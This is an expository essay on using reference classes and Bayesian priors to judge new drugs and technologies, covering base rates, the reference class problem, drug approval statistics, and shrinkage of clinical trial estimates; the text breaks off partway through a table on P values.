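# Using Similar Past Cases to Judge New Technologies and Medical Treatments

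## How past cases become a prior

Reference-class reasoning is the practice of judging something new by how similar things turned out before. A regulator might use it to decide whether to approve a medicine that only a few thousand people have taken, or an engineer might use it to estimate the failure rate of a machine that nobody has run for long. Either way, someone has to decide whether to allow the product's use before it has a record of its own, because that record comes from use. The evaluator can instead draw on a set of earlier cases, called the *reference class*. The *base rate* is the share of that class in which the outcome of interest occurred, such as the share of earlier drugs that damaged the liver.

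### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, describes how he came across the idea by accident. In the 1970s he formed a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, with a couple of chapters written, he asked everyone to note down privately how long the rest would take. Everyone, including Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, guessed between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox thought that about 40% had never finished. Of those that had, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten, and he rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but nobody ever used the book.

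Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two ways of forecasting. An *inside view* is based on the details of the case itself, such as the number of chapters planned and the months each has taken so far. An *outside view* is based on the outcomes of similar cases. Kahneman claims only that a well-chosen class of cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and can expose an inside view that is far from it. He calls the outside view's accuracy in this story a fluke and doesn't treat it as proof that the method works.

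The team knew the statistics but did not use them. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives an earlier account of the same meeting, which the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes at length. In that account, the people in the room had professional expertise in the logic of forecasting, and they stopped discussing the comparison even though none of them disputed it.

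*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Department of Defense, introduced the distinction between "singular" information, about the case at hand, and "distributional" information, about how similar cases turned out. It argued that people rely on singular information even when they have little of it. This is a particular problem in planning. A building opens on time only if there is no strike, late delivery or freak weather, each of which is unlikely. But if ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65%. A planner who considers the mishaps one by one tends to miss this, whereas the completion dates of earlier buildings already reflect the delays that such mishaps caused.

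Kahneman and Tversky proposed moving a forecast towards the class average, and moving it further when the outcome is less predictable. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. Suppose the editor can also pick the better seller out of a pair 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert that 80% into a predictability score of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1) and keep only that fraction of the gap between the editor's estimate and the average. The adjusted forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment *shrinkage*. Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later used the same idea to build reference class forecasting, a practical method for large projects.

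### From a base rate to a prior

To combine a base rate from past cases with new evidence, an evaluator has to turn it into a *prior*, the probability distribution held for an unknown quantity before the new evidence is counted. Kahneman and Tversky warned that a prior is not the same as a base rate. A base rate is distributional information, meaning that it is about other cases. A prior can reflect anything known before the new evidence is counted, so a prior for a new drug may draw on the drug's own chemistry and animal tests as well as on the results of similar drugs.

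*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives an example of using past cases to set a prior. If several closely related drugs have failed, it would be natural to begin the next trial with a sceptical prior, one that gives little credence to a large benefit. The draft adds that this has not been standard practice.

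Two more terms complete the machinery. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data on the supposition that a given hypothesis is true. The *posterior* is the distribution held after the prior has absorbed the new evidence. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis H and data D,

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D \mid H)\,P(H) + P(D \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

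The numerator is the probability that the hypothesis is true and the data come out as they did. The denominator adds up the probabilities of every way the data could have come out like that. When the unknown can take any value in a range, the sum becomes an integral, as in Ji (2026), *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, but the logic is the same.

Anyone who uses the base rate of a class as the prior for a new member judges that, before any results arrive, nothing known about that member sets it apart from the others in a way that affects the outcome. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*. It can fail, for example, when a new drug is known to share the chemical feature that made some of its relatives toxic. Deciding which earlier cases to include is also hard.

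### Whether a drug is harmful, and how often it harms

Suppose that 10% of similar drugs have injured the liver. That figure can inform the prior probability that the new drug is one of the harmful ones, which is a single number because the answer is yes or no. It is not the risk that a patient taking the new drug will be injured. The share of patients injured differs from drug to drug, so the prior for the new drug's injury rate has to be a distribution of rates across drugs.

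The chance that a new drug is harmful is different from the rate at which a harmful drug injures patients, and combining them can mislead an evaluator. If one drug in ten is harmful, and a harmful drug injures 1 patient in 100, then someone about to take a randomly chosen new drug runs a risk of 1 in 1,000. That average is correct, and it may be what the patient wants to know. But nine in ten drugs in the class injure no one and the rest injure 1 patient in 100, so an evaluator who plans a trial around the average will be looking for an injury rate that no drug has.

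Now let a trial of 300 patients end without a single liver injury. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a harmless drug never produces one. If a harmful drug injures 1 patient in 100, the chance that it would spare all 300 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or 4.9%. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{0.049 \times 0.10}{0.049 \times 0.10 + 1 \times 0.90} \approx 0.005$$

The probability that the drug is harmful has dropped from 10% to about 0.5%. But if a harmful drug injures only 1 patient in 1,000, such a trial would show no injuries 74% of the time, and the same result would lower the probability only to 7.6%.

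| Injury rate of a harmful drug | Chance it injures none of 300 patients | Probability the drug is harmful after 300 patients without injury | After 3,000 patients without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 9.7% | 7.6% |

In the bottom row, the evaluator learns almost nothing from the trial of 300, because a harmful drug would have produced the same clean result 97 times in 100. An evaluator who began at 30% would end at 29.4%, and one who began at 1% would end at 0.97%, so they would still disagree about as much as before. When a trial is unlikely to reveal a harm, the posterior depends almost entirely on the prior. Readers therefore cannot judge how reassuring "no injuries were seen" is unless the evaluator also says how likely that result was for a harmful drug.

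The bottom row is the realistic one for liver injury. FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), an earlier guidance, puts the usual number of people in a new drug application at 1,000 to 3,000. Most of the drugs that companies withdrew because of liver damage had caused death or a transplant in 1 patient in 10,000 or fewer. FDA approved the diabetes drug troglitazone in January 1997, after trials in which none of the 2,510 people who took it had liver failure. The guidance puts its rate of severe liver injury at about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 10,000. At those rates, a group of 2,510 would contain no cases between 43% and 78% of the time, so the trial results were only weak evidence that the drug was safe for the liver.

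One solution is to watch for a warning sign that is more common than the harm itself. A drug can damage liver cells badly enough that bilirubin, a waste product the liver normally clears, builds up in the blood. When nothing else explains the buildup, roughly one in ten of these patients dies or needs a transplant. FDA reviewers call this pattern Hy's Law, after the physician Hyman Zimmerman. A drug that causes severe injury in 1 patient in 10,000 should therefore produce the warning pattern in about 1 in 1,000. If none of 3,000 closely watched patients shows it, the evaluator can move up a row in the table, and the probability that the drug is harmful falls to 0.5% instead of 7.6%. (The pattern did appear in the troglitazone trials, where two patients had very high liver enzymes together with jaundice.) The one-in-ten figure also comes from earlier drugs, so past cases supply part of the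 likelihood here as well as the prior.

In practice nobody knows in advance how often a harmful drug would injure patients, so the prior has to cover both whether the drug is harmful and how often it would cause harm. If we keep the 90% chance that the drug is harmless and split the remaining 10% equally among the three rates in the table, the probability that the drug is harmful falls to 6.1% after 300 patients without injury. The rate of 1 in 100 now accounts for less than 3% of that probability, down from a third, while 1 in 10,000 accounts for more than half. The trial has made harm somewhat less likely, but if the drug is harmful, the harm is now more likely to be of the rare kind that another trial of the same size would also miss.

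### Counting a prior in patients

Three possible rates make for easy arithmetic, but a real rate can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The usual prior for such a quantity is the Beta distribution, which has two settings, *a* and *b*. It gives a rate θ a probability density proportional to

$$\theta^{\,a-1}(1-\theta)^{\,b-1}$$

A beta prior is easy to update with new data. If *y* of *n* patients have the event, the likelihood is proportional to θʸ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʸ. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood only adds to the exponents, so a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior becomes a Beta(*a* + *y*, *b* + *n* − *y*) posterior. Ji calls *a* and *b* "pseudo-counts". The evaluator starts as if *a* patients had already had the event and *b* had not, then adds the new patients to those counts.

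A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and is worth *a* + *b* observations, its *effective sample size*. Suppose every drug in a class causes a certain side effect, at rates that average 1% of patients. Beta(2, 198) and Beta(20, 1,980) both have a mean of 1%, but the first is worth 200 patients and the second 2,000. If a trial of a new drug in the class then finds no cases of the side effect in 300 patients, the 200-patient prior gives a posterior mean of 2/500, or 0.4%. The 2,000-patient prior gives 20/2,300, or 0.87%, which is still close to 1%. Even the flat prior Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, counts as two observations.

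This simple count applies to the Beta distribution. Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* that the calculation is harder for more complicated priors and that different methods can give different answers. No single pair of pseudo-counts can represent the liver prior above, because most of its weight is on a rate of exactly zero.

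Where should the number of imagined patients come from? A natural guess is the number of real patients in the earlier trials, and it is usually much too high. *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* sets out the relation that matters: a Beta distribution with mean *p* and effective sample size *m* has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/(*m* + 1). Turned round, this says that if the true rates of past drugs average *p* and differ from one another with standard deviation *s*, then

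$$m = \frac{p(1-p)}{s^2} - 1$$

If the drugs' rates average 1% with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, *m* is about 200. If the rates are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points, *m* is about 2,000. The formula does not include the number of patients in each earlier drug's trials. In the first example, even if trials with 100,000 patients measured each old drug's rate very precisely, the prior for the next drug would still be worth about 200 patients, because the old drugs' true rates differ.

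## Choosing which past cases count

A new cancer drug is also a new drug, a product of its company and perhaps a close relative of an earlier medicine. Each description puts it in a different class of past cases, and these classes can have very different base rates. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the *reference class problem*.

### From Venn's Englishman to homogeneous classes

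The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In his invented example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). A consumptive Englishman deciding whether to go has a 90% chance of harm if judged as an Englishman, but a 90% chance of benefit if judged as a consumptive. Both figures can be correct because consumptive Englishmen are a minority of each group.

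In the 1940s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works when one class contains another, so records of consumptive Englishmen in Madeira would override records of Englishmen in general. But if nobody has kept records of consumptive Englishmen there, the rule can't determine which class to use for Venn's patient, because neither the class of Englishmen nor the class of consumptives contains the other.

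The narrowest class would contain only cases identical to the one at hand. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, give the example of an insurer estimating the chance that a client will die within a year. Nobody else matches the client in every respect, so the class is empty. Once the year is over, the class contains only the client, and its base rate is either 0% or 100%, which is useless as a forecast.

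The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed narrowing a class until it is *homogeneous*, meaning that no further division would change the chance of the outcome. If cancer drugs do better when doctors choose the patients by a genetic test, "cancer drugs" is not homogeneous and the evaluator should split it. But there are endless ways to divide a class, and in a small sample some of the divisions will look important by luck. Roth and Tolbert note that nobody can verify homogeneity with a finite amount of data, so an evaluator can use Salmon's test to reject a class but not to confirm one.

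Roth and Tolbert also discuss a puzzle about Alfred, one of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 of whom paid. The crowd included 10 former boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on the class. These particular numbers imply that he did pay, although Roth and Tolbert treat the question as open. Only 10 people paid, so the 9 paying scouts and 2 paying Canadians must include someone who is both, and only Alfred is. If 20 people had paid, the question would remain open. Still, an evaluator who picks one class and ignores the rest may miss information that comes from combining them.

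### What a Bayesian still has to choose

The reference class problem is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the main rival definitions face it too.

The classical account defines probability as the share of equally possible outcomes that are favourable. For a drug's chance of reaching the market, this suggests 1/2 if the outcomes are reaching it or not, but 1/3 if they are approval, rejection and abandonment by the drug's maker. The logical account defines probability as how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence included and the language used to describe it. The propensity account treats probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and someone has to say which features make two set-ups the same. For example, they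 would have to decide whether a second trial of a drug repeats the first if the patients are ten years older.

Subjectivists, who treat probability as a person's degree of belief, can avoid choosing a reference class by accepting any consistent set of beliefs. Hájek replies that such a theory gives no guidance about what to believe. Once it requires beliefs to match known frequencies, somebody has to choose which frequencies. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly concluded that calling a patient's risk a degree of belief doesn't settle which facts ought to constrain it.

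Hájek's own solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The patient has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, but no single chance independent of such conditions. This removes the philosophical puzzle, but the patient still has to choose which probability to use when deciding whether to board the ship.

A Bayesian can answer that well by conditioning on everything known. The relevant probability is then the one for a consumptive Englishman, whether or not anyone has records of such people. I think this is better described as an instruction than a solution, because the probability still has to be estimated. Instead of choosing a class, the Bayesian must decide which features to include, how they combine, and how relevant one group's record is to another.

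### The chance that regulators approve a new drug

Suppose a company is about to start human trials of a cancer drug and wants to know the drug's chance of approval. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 trials test it in larger groups.

In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) analysed 406,038 database entries on trials from 2000 to 2015. They counted each use of a drug against one disease as a separate programme and found that 13.8% of industry programmes entering Phase 1 ended in approval. The figure was 33.4% for vaccines against infectious disease and 3.4% for cancer.

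Their method affects the estimate almost as much as the choice of class does. They followed each programme's whole path from Phase 1 to approval, and if a programme had records for Phases 1 and 3 but none for Phase 2, they assumed it had passed Phase 2. Earlier researchers had multiplied the success rates observed in each phase without filling such gaps. On the same data, that earlier method gives 6.9%, half the rate they found.

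More recent figures differ too. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from the company that sells the underlying database, put the success rate at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, down from 10.4% in an analysis published ten years earlier. IQVIA (2026), a research company that serves the drug industry, described success rates as steady. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 14.3% across 18 large companies, with individual companies ranging from 8.1% to 22.8%. That study counted each active ingredient once, at its first approval. If an ingredient failed in five diseases and succeeded in a sixth, the study would count one success, while the other analyses would count one success and five failures.

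Now suppose the company will use a *biomarker*, a measurable trait such as a mutation in the tumour, to choose patients. Wong and colleagues found that cancer programmes that did this had a 10.7% chance of approval, against 1.6% for those that didn't. These figures come from the phase-by-phase method, so they should be compared with their phase-by-phase rate for all cancer programmes, 2.1%, rather than the 3.4% above.

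| Past cases | Share approved | Method of counting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programmes, 2000–2015 | 13.8% | Whole paths | Wong and colleagues |
| All programmes, 2000–2015 | 6.9% | Phase by phase | Wong and colleagues |
| All programmes, 2014–2023 | 6.7% | Phase by phase | Chancellor |
| Ingredients at 18 large companies, 2006–2022 | 14.3% | First approvals | Schuhmacher and colleagues |
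| Cancer, 2000–2015 | 3.4% | Whole paths | Wong and colleagues |
| Cancer, 2005–2015 | 2.1% | Phase by phase | Wong and colleagues |
| Cancer, 2014–2023 | 4.7% | Phase by phase | Chancellor |
| Cancer with a biomarker, 2005–2015 | 10.7% | Phase by phase | Wong and colleagues |

The advantage of using biomarkers depends on which trials count as biomarker trials. When Wong and colleagues added trials that were only evaluating new biomarkers, the overall difference between programmes with and without biomarkers was no longer significant. But *Does biomarker use in oncology improve clinical trial failure risk?*, which analysed 745 drugs for four cancers, found that drugs with biomarkers were nearly five times as likely to move to approval at any given time.

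Genetic support is harder to turn into a success rate. A drug has it when variation in the gene for its target is linked to the disease it treats. Minikel, Painter and colleagues estimated in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024) that this support multiplies the chance of success by 2.6. They counted pairs of a target and a disease, and about 7% of the pairs that reached human trials had genetic support. If 14% of all these pairs succeed, then about 33% of those with support succeed and about 13% of the rest. But several drugs can share a pair, and the pair succeeds if any of them is approved, so 33% is too high for any single drug.

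Most of this genetic evidence was also found after the drug programmes had begun, whereas a forecaster has only what is known today. In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) checked whether the link also holds for later outcomes, and found that it does for diseases caused by a single gene. The ratio also depends on which trial records are used. In *ct-validation*, Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026) reproduced a ratio of about 2.6 on the original trial data, but got only 1.5 to 1.6 from a broader collection of public records. The overall success rate in that collection was 36%, compared with 14% in the original data, which leaves less room for a high ratio.

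No published rate covers cancer drugs with both a biomarker and genetic support. Multiplying 10.7% by 2.6 gives an estimate of 28%, which is valid only if the two advantages are independent. In cancer, the biomarker is often a mutation in the gene the drug targets, so multiplying may count the same advantage twice. A Bayesian who conditions on everything known still has to judge how much the two advantages overlap.

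### Precision against relevance

A broad class gives a precise answer to the wrong question, and a narrow one gives an imprecise answer to the right question. Suppose the narrow class is the right one, with a true success rate *p*, and the evaluator has *n* past cases from it. The expected squared error of the observed rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A very large broad class has almost no sampling error, but if its rate differs from *p* by *d*, using it costs a squared error of *d*². The narrow class is therefore the better choice when

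$$n > \frac{p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

If the true rate is 10% and the broad class has a rate of 2%, 15 cases are enough for the narrow class to give a better estimate. If the broad class has a rate of 9%, it takes more than 900. The evaluator doesn't know *d*, the difference between the true rate and the broad class's rate, and can estimate it only from the same few cases.

Wong and colleagues' figures for heart drugs show how unreliable an estimate from a narrow class can be. Programmes with a biomarker had an estimated 85.7% chance of approval, against 9.3% for the others. But the 85.7% rests on only 14 observations. Six of seven programmes passed Phase 1, all five passed Phase 2 and both passed Phase 3. Starting each phase from the flat prior Beta(1, 1), which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, lowers the estimate to 7/9 × 6/7 × 3/4, or 50%. Wong and colleagues caution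 against reading much into the biomarker results outside cancer.

Legal scholars have faced the same trade-off, because opposing sides in court can each propose a class that suits them. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) concedes that the problem is everywhere, but denies that it rules out formal analysis, so long as everyone accepts that choosing a class takes judgement. Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, proposed treating the choice as statistical model selection. A well-known tool for this is the Akaike information criterion,

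$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

where *k* is the number of rates the model estimates and *L* is the probability of the data under the best-fitting rates. Lower is better. Splitting a class always improves the fit, or at least never worsens it, but each extra rate adds a penalty of 2.

Among cancer programmes in Phase 3, 63.6% of the 77 with a biomarker won approval, against 33.6% of the 1,159 without. Giving the two groups separate rates lowers the AIC by about 25 compared with a single rate, which strongly supports the split. Among heart drugs in Phase 2, all five programmes with a biomarker passed, against 38% of the rest, and the split lowers the AIC by about 8. The AIC therefore favours a separate class of only five cases, with an estimated success rate of 100%. AIC is an approximation that works best in large samples, and it compares only the classes that someone has proposed. It can help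 to show that a distinction matters, but the evaluator should still shrink the estimated rate of a very small class.

### Making many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert accept that data can't settle which class of past cases is right for one person or one drug. They argue that the problem is less severe for those who make many predictions, such as a hospital that estimates every patient's risk of readmission.

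Suppose two models match the observed readmission rates in every class the hospital has checked, but one gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk each and the other gives the same patients 30%. The hospital can treat those 1,000 patients as a new class. If 28% of them are readmitted, the first model is wrong about that class, and the hospital can correct it. Each correction reduces the model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end. By then the two models disagree substantially about only a small share of patients.

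Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 data points are enough for a tolerance of five percentage points on 95% of cases. A hospital system can collect that many. Wong and colleagues had more than that for drugs, with 41,040 development paths, but a five-point tolerance is wider than the gap between 2.1% and 6.9%. The procedure also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, whereas the overall success rate in Wong and colleagues' data fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013. For a new kind of machine, there may be only a dozen earlier cases.

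More powerful software doesn't remove the difficulty of choosing which past cases count. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) examines whether deep neural networks, which can learn from many features at once, solve this problem. Roth and Tolbert argue that they don't, and point out that equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same person.

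### Degrees of likeness

So far each past case has been either in the class or out of it. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti found a way to treat similarity as a matter of degree. He began from the judgement that cases are exchangeable, which formally means that the probability of a set of results doesn't depend on their order. For example, two approvals followed by a failure are as probable as a failure followed by two approvals.

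De Finetti proved that anyone who would make this judgement about a sequence of any length must reason as if all the cases shared one unknown success rate θ. The probability of a particular sequence with *y* successes in *n* cases is then

$$\int_0^1 \theta^{\,y}(1-\theta)^{\,n-y}\,dF(\theta)$$

where *F* is the prior distribution for θ. A judgement about which cases are alike thus commits the evaluator to having a prior, though it doesn't fix what the prior should be.

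In 1938 de Finetti extended the idea to *partial exchangeability*. The cases now fall into types, and order is irrelevant within each type but not across types. With two types, the formula becomes

$$\int\!\!\int \theta_1^{\,y_1}(1-\theta_1)^{\,n_1-y_1}\,\theta_2^{\,y_2}(1-\theta_2)^{\,n_2-y_2}\,dF(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

Each type has its own rate, and the joint prior *F* expresses how closely the evaluator expects the rates to be related. If the evaluator is certain that the rates are equal, the types form a single class. If the rates are independent under *F*, results for one type are irrelevant to estimating the other's rate.

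Most past cases are neither unrelated to the new one nor identical to it. Suppose an evaluator expects an older and a newer kind of implant each to fail in 10% of patients, and is equally uncertain about both. A large body of records then shows that the older kind fails in 20%. The estimate for the newer kind stays at 10% if the evaluator judged the two rates to be unrelated, and rises to 20% if the evaluator judged them to be identical. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 15%, assuming the expected rate for one kind changes in proportion to the change in the other's rate.

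The evaluator has to justify the choice of 0.5, but no longer has to declare the old implants either relevant or irrelevant. Records of many earlier pairs of implants could help estimate this number. Without such records, the evaluator has to rely on engineering or medical knowledge. FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials lists criteria for making such judgements about earlier data.

### Guarding against a convenient choice

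*Multitudinous outside views*, a forum post on forecasting, points out that there is no single outside view, because picking similar events requires a prior idea of what counts as similar. This leaves room for motivated choices, and another post, *By what metric do you judge a reference class?*, warns that a forecaster can almost always find a class of cases that gives the desired result. In drug development, *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 review, gathered 60 estimates of the failure rate from 25 publications, so a forecaster has many to choose from.

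One safeguard is to write down the criteria for choosing past cases before looking up any success rates. The evaluator should state what counts as a case, what counts as a success, which years to include, and which features make a past case similar enough. There should be a reason to think each feature affects the outcome, and people must have been able to know about it when the earlier product was at the same stage as the new one. Genetic evidence discovered after a product was approved therefore can't be used. It also helps if the person who sets the criteria has no stake in the answer.

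Another approach is to report several classes, counted in the same way. For a cancer drug with a biomarker, Wong and colleagues' phase-by-phase figures for 2005 to 2015 give success rates of 5.7% for all programmes, 2.1% for cancer, 10.3% for programmes with a biomarker and 10.7% for cancer programmes with one. Averaging the four would make little sense, because the same programmes appear in more than one class, but listing them lets a reader see where they disagree. If the company needs a 5% chance to justify the trials, only the cancer rate is too low, and most of the programmes behind that rate had no biomarker. The question is then whether this drug's biomarker is as good as the earlier ones. If a 1% chance would be enough, all four rates support going ahead, so nobody has to choose between them.

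## What earlier trials predict about a new treatment

An evaluator who has chosen a class of earlier drugs for comparison still has to estimate how well the new one will work. The class's approval rate can't provide that estimate, because approval is a yes-or-no outcome that doesn't measure the size of a drug's effect.

Suppose a company has a new drug meant to prevent deaths from heart failure, and researchers have already tested ten similar drugs against a placebo. They report each effect as an *odds ratio*, the odds of dying with the drug divided by the odds of dying without it. A ratio of 0.82 means the drug lowers the odds by 18%, and a ratio of 1 means it doesn't change them. Statisticians work with the logarithm of the ratio, which is 0 when the drug has no effect and treats halving the odds as a change of the same size as doubling them.

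### The mean and the spread

A *hierarchical model* turns such a record into a prediction. The true effect of drug *j*, written β, differs from the class mean μ by an amount with standard deviation τ, the between-case spread. A trial then yields an estimate *b*, which misses the true effect by a chance error. The typical size of that error is the trial's standard error, *s*:

$$\beta_j \sim N(\mu,\ \tau^2), \qquad b_j \sim N(\beta_j,\ s_j^2)$$

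The estimates vary more than the true effects because they also include chance errors. If the ten estimates have a standard deviation of 0.25 and each trial has a standard error of 0.15, the standard deviation of the true effects is √(0.25² − 0.15²), or 0.2. For this reason, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, warn against forecasting from the raw scatter of past results.

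Suppose the average log odds ratio for a class of drugs is −0.2, an odds ratio of 0.82, and the standard deviation of the true effects across drugs is 0.2. If the evaluator knew both numbers exactly, the next drug's true log odds ratio would have a 95% chance of lying within 1.96 × 0.2 of the mean, an odds ratio between 0.55 and 1.21. About one drug in six would raise the odds of death, even though the class lowers them on average.

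The variance of the prediction is τ² plus the squared standard error of the mean, because the evaluator doesn't know the mean exactly. Including more past drugs reduces the standard error but not τ².

Published analyses often give only the average effect and its confidence interval, which don't show how much the effect varies between studies. Higgins and colleagues compared eight real trials of albumin, a blood protein given to critically ill patients, with 80 invented studies. Both sets had the same average and standard error, but results varied widely across the invented studies, while the albumin trials showed no sign of real differences in effect.

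### When only a few drugs came before

A common formula for the prediction interval, which *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes as an ad hoc adjustment, is

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}$$

where *k* is the number of past cases. The multiplier *t* is close to 2 when *k* is large and grows quickly when *k* is small. The table applies the formula to the heart drugs, keeping the estimated mean and spread the same throughout.

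| Past drugs | 95% interval for the class average | 95% interval for the next drug |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 to 1.09 | 0.04 to 19 |
| 5 | 0.66 to 1.02 | 0.39 to 1.70 |
| 10 | 0.70 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 1.34 |
| 30 | 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.54 to 1.25 |

The range in the first row is absurd because three drugs give almost no information about the spread. If the three happen to be alike, a varied class will look uniform. Even if trials had measured each drug perfectly, an observed spread of 0.2 among three drugs would be compatible with a true spread from 0.10 to 1.26. With 30 drugs, the range would be 0.16 to 0.27.

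The Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews is a large library of reviews that gather the trials of a treatment, often pooling them in a *meta-analysis*. *Meta-analysis with a single study* (van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman, 2024) reports that about three quarters of Cochrane meta-analyses contain five studies or fewer. The paper therefore uses data from other treatments to estimate how much a treatment's effect varies between trials. From 1,635 of the larger meta-analyses, covering 18,368 trials, it estimates that this spread has a median of 0.16, with half of the values between 0.09 and 0.30. The unit is roughly the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. On the same scale, the median size of a treatment's average effect is 0.28.

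An evaluator with three past cases can use that distribution as a prior for the spread. However, the distribution describes repeated trials of the same treatment. Different drugs in a class also differ chemically, so the spread between them is probably larger.

### Combining the class with a new trial

The new heart drug now has its own trial, with an odds ratio of 0.55. The log of that ratio is −0.6 and its standard error is 0.3, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 0.99. The result is barely statistically significant, meaning that a drug with no effect would produce a result at least this extreme less than 5% of the time.

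When the prior and the chance errors are both normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the class mean and the trial's estimate:

$$\hat\beta = B\mu + (1-B)\,b, \qquad B = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}$$

Here *B* is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.04), or 0.69. The combined estimate is 0.69 × (−0.2) + 0.31 × (−0.6) = −0.32, an odds ratio of 0.72. The 95% interval now runs from 0.52 to 1.00. The class counts for more than the drug's own trial because the spread of effects within the class (0.2) is smaller than the trial's standard error (0.3), so membership in the class is a more precise guide to the drug's effect than this trial is.

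A trial nine times as large would have a standard error of 0.1, which would lower *B* to 0.2. The same observed result would then give a combined odds ratio of 0.59. Allowing for uncertainty about the mean matters much less, since with ten earlier drugs it changes the original combined odds ratio only from 0.72 to 0.71.

### A prior from 23,551 trials

Some treatments don't closely resemble any earlier one. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021) asked what an evaluator could infer just from knowing that a result came from a randomised trial. They took 23,551 such trials from the Cochrane database and recorded only the estimated effect on each trial's first or primary outcome and its standard error.

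The *z-value* is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the *signal-to-noise ratio* is the unknown true effect divided by the same standard error. The z-value equals the signal-to-noise ratio plus a chance error with a standard deviation of 1, so the subtraction used for the ten heart drugs also works here. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn modelled the z-values as a mixture of four normal distributions centred on zero, then subtracted 1 from the variance of each.

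| Share of trials | Standard deviation of z-values | Standard deviation of signal-to-noise ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| 31% | 1.74 | 1.42 |
| 30% | 2.38 | 2.16 |
| 7% | 5.73 | 5.64 |

In the median trial, the true effect is only 0.83 standard errors from zero, which gives the trial a 13% chance of reaching statistical significance. This chance, given the true effect, is the trial's *achieved power*. It averages 28% across trials, and only about 12% of trials reach the 80% that planners usually aim for. Trials can fall short even when planners calculate correctly, because they choose a trial size that would detect a worthwhile benefit, and most treatments turn out to have a smaller one.

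When a trial has low power, a significant result exaggerates the size of the effect. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.83 standard errors, any significant estimate is at least 2.4 times too large, and the average exaggeration is about threefold. But a reader doesn't know a given trial's power, and trials with more power are more likely to produce significant results. Among all trials whose estimates fall exactly on the threshold, the median exaggeration is a factor of 1.7.

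Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2024) used the same distribution in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* to help readers of medical journals interpret P values. A P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment had no effect.

| P value | Median exaggeration | 95% interval contains the true effect | Estimate has the right direction | Identical trial would be significant in the same direction |
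|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1.74 | 94% | 91% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.56 | 90% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 1.41 | 87% | 98% | 48% |
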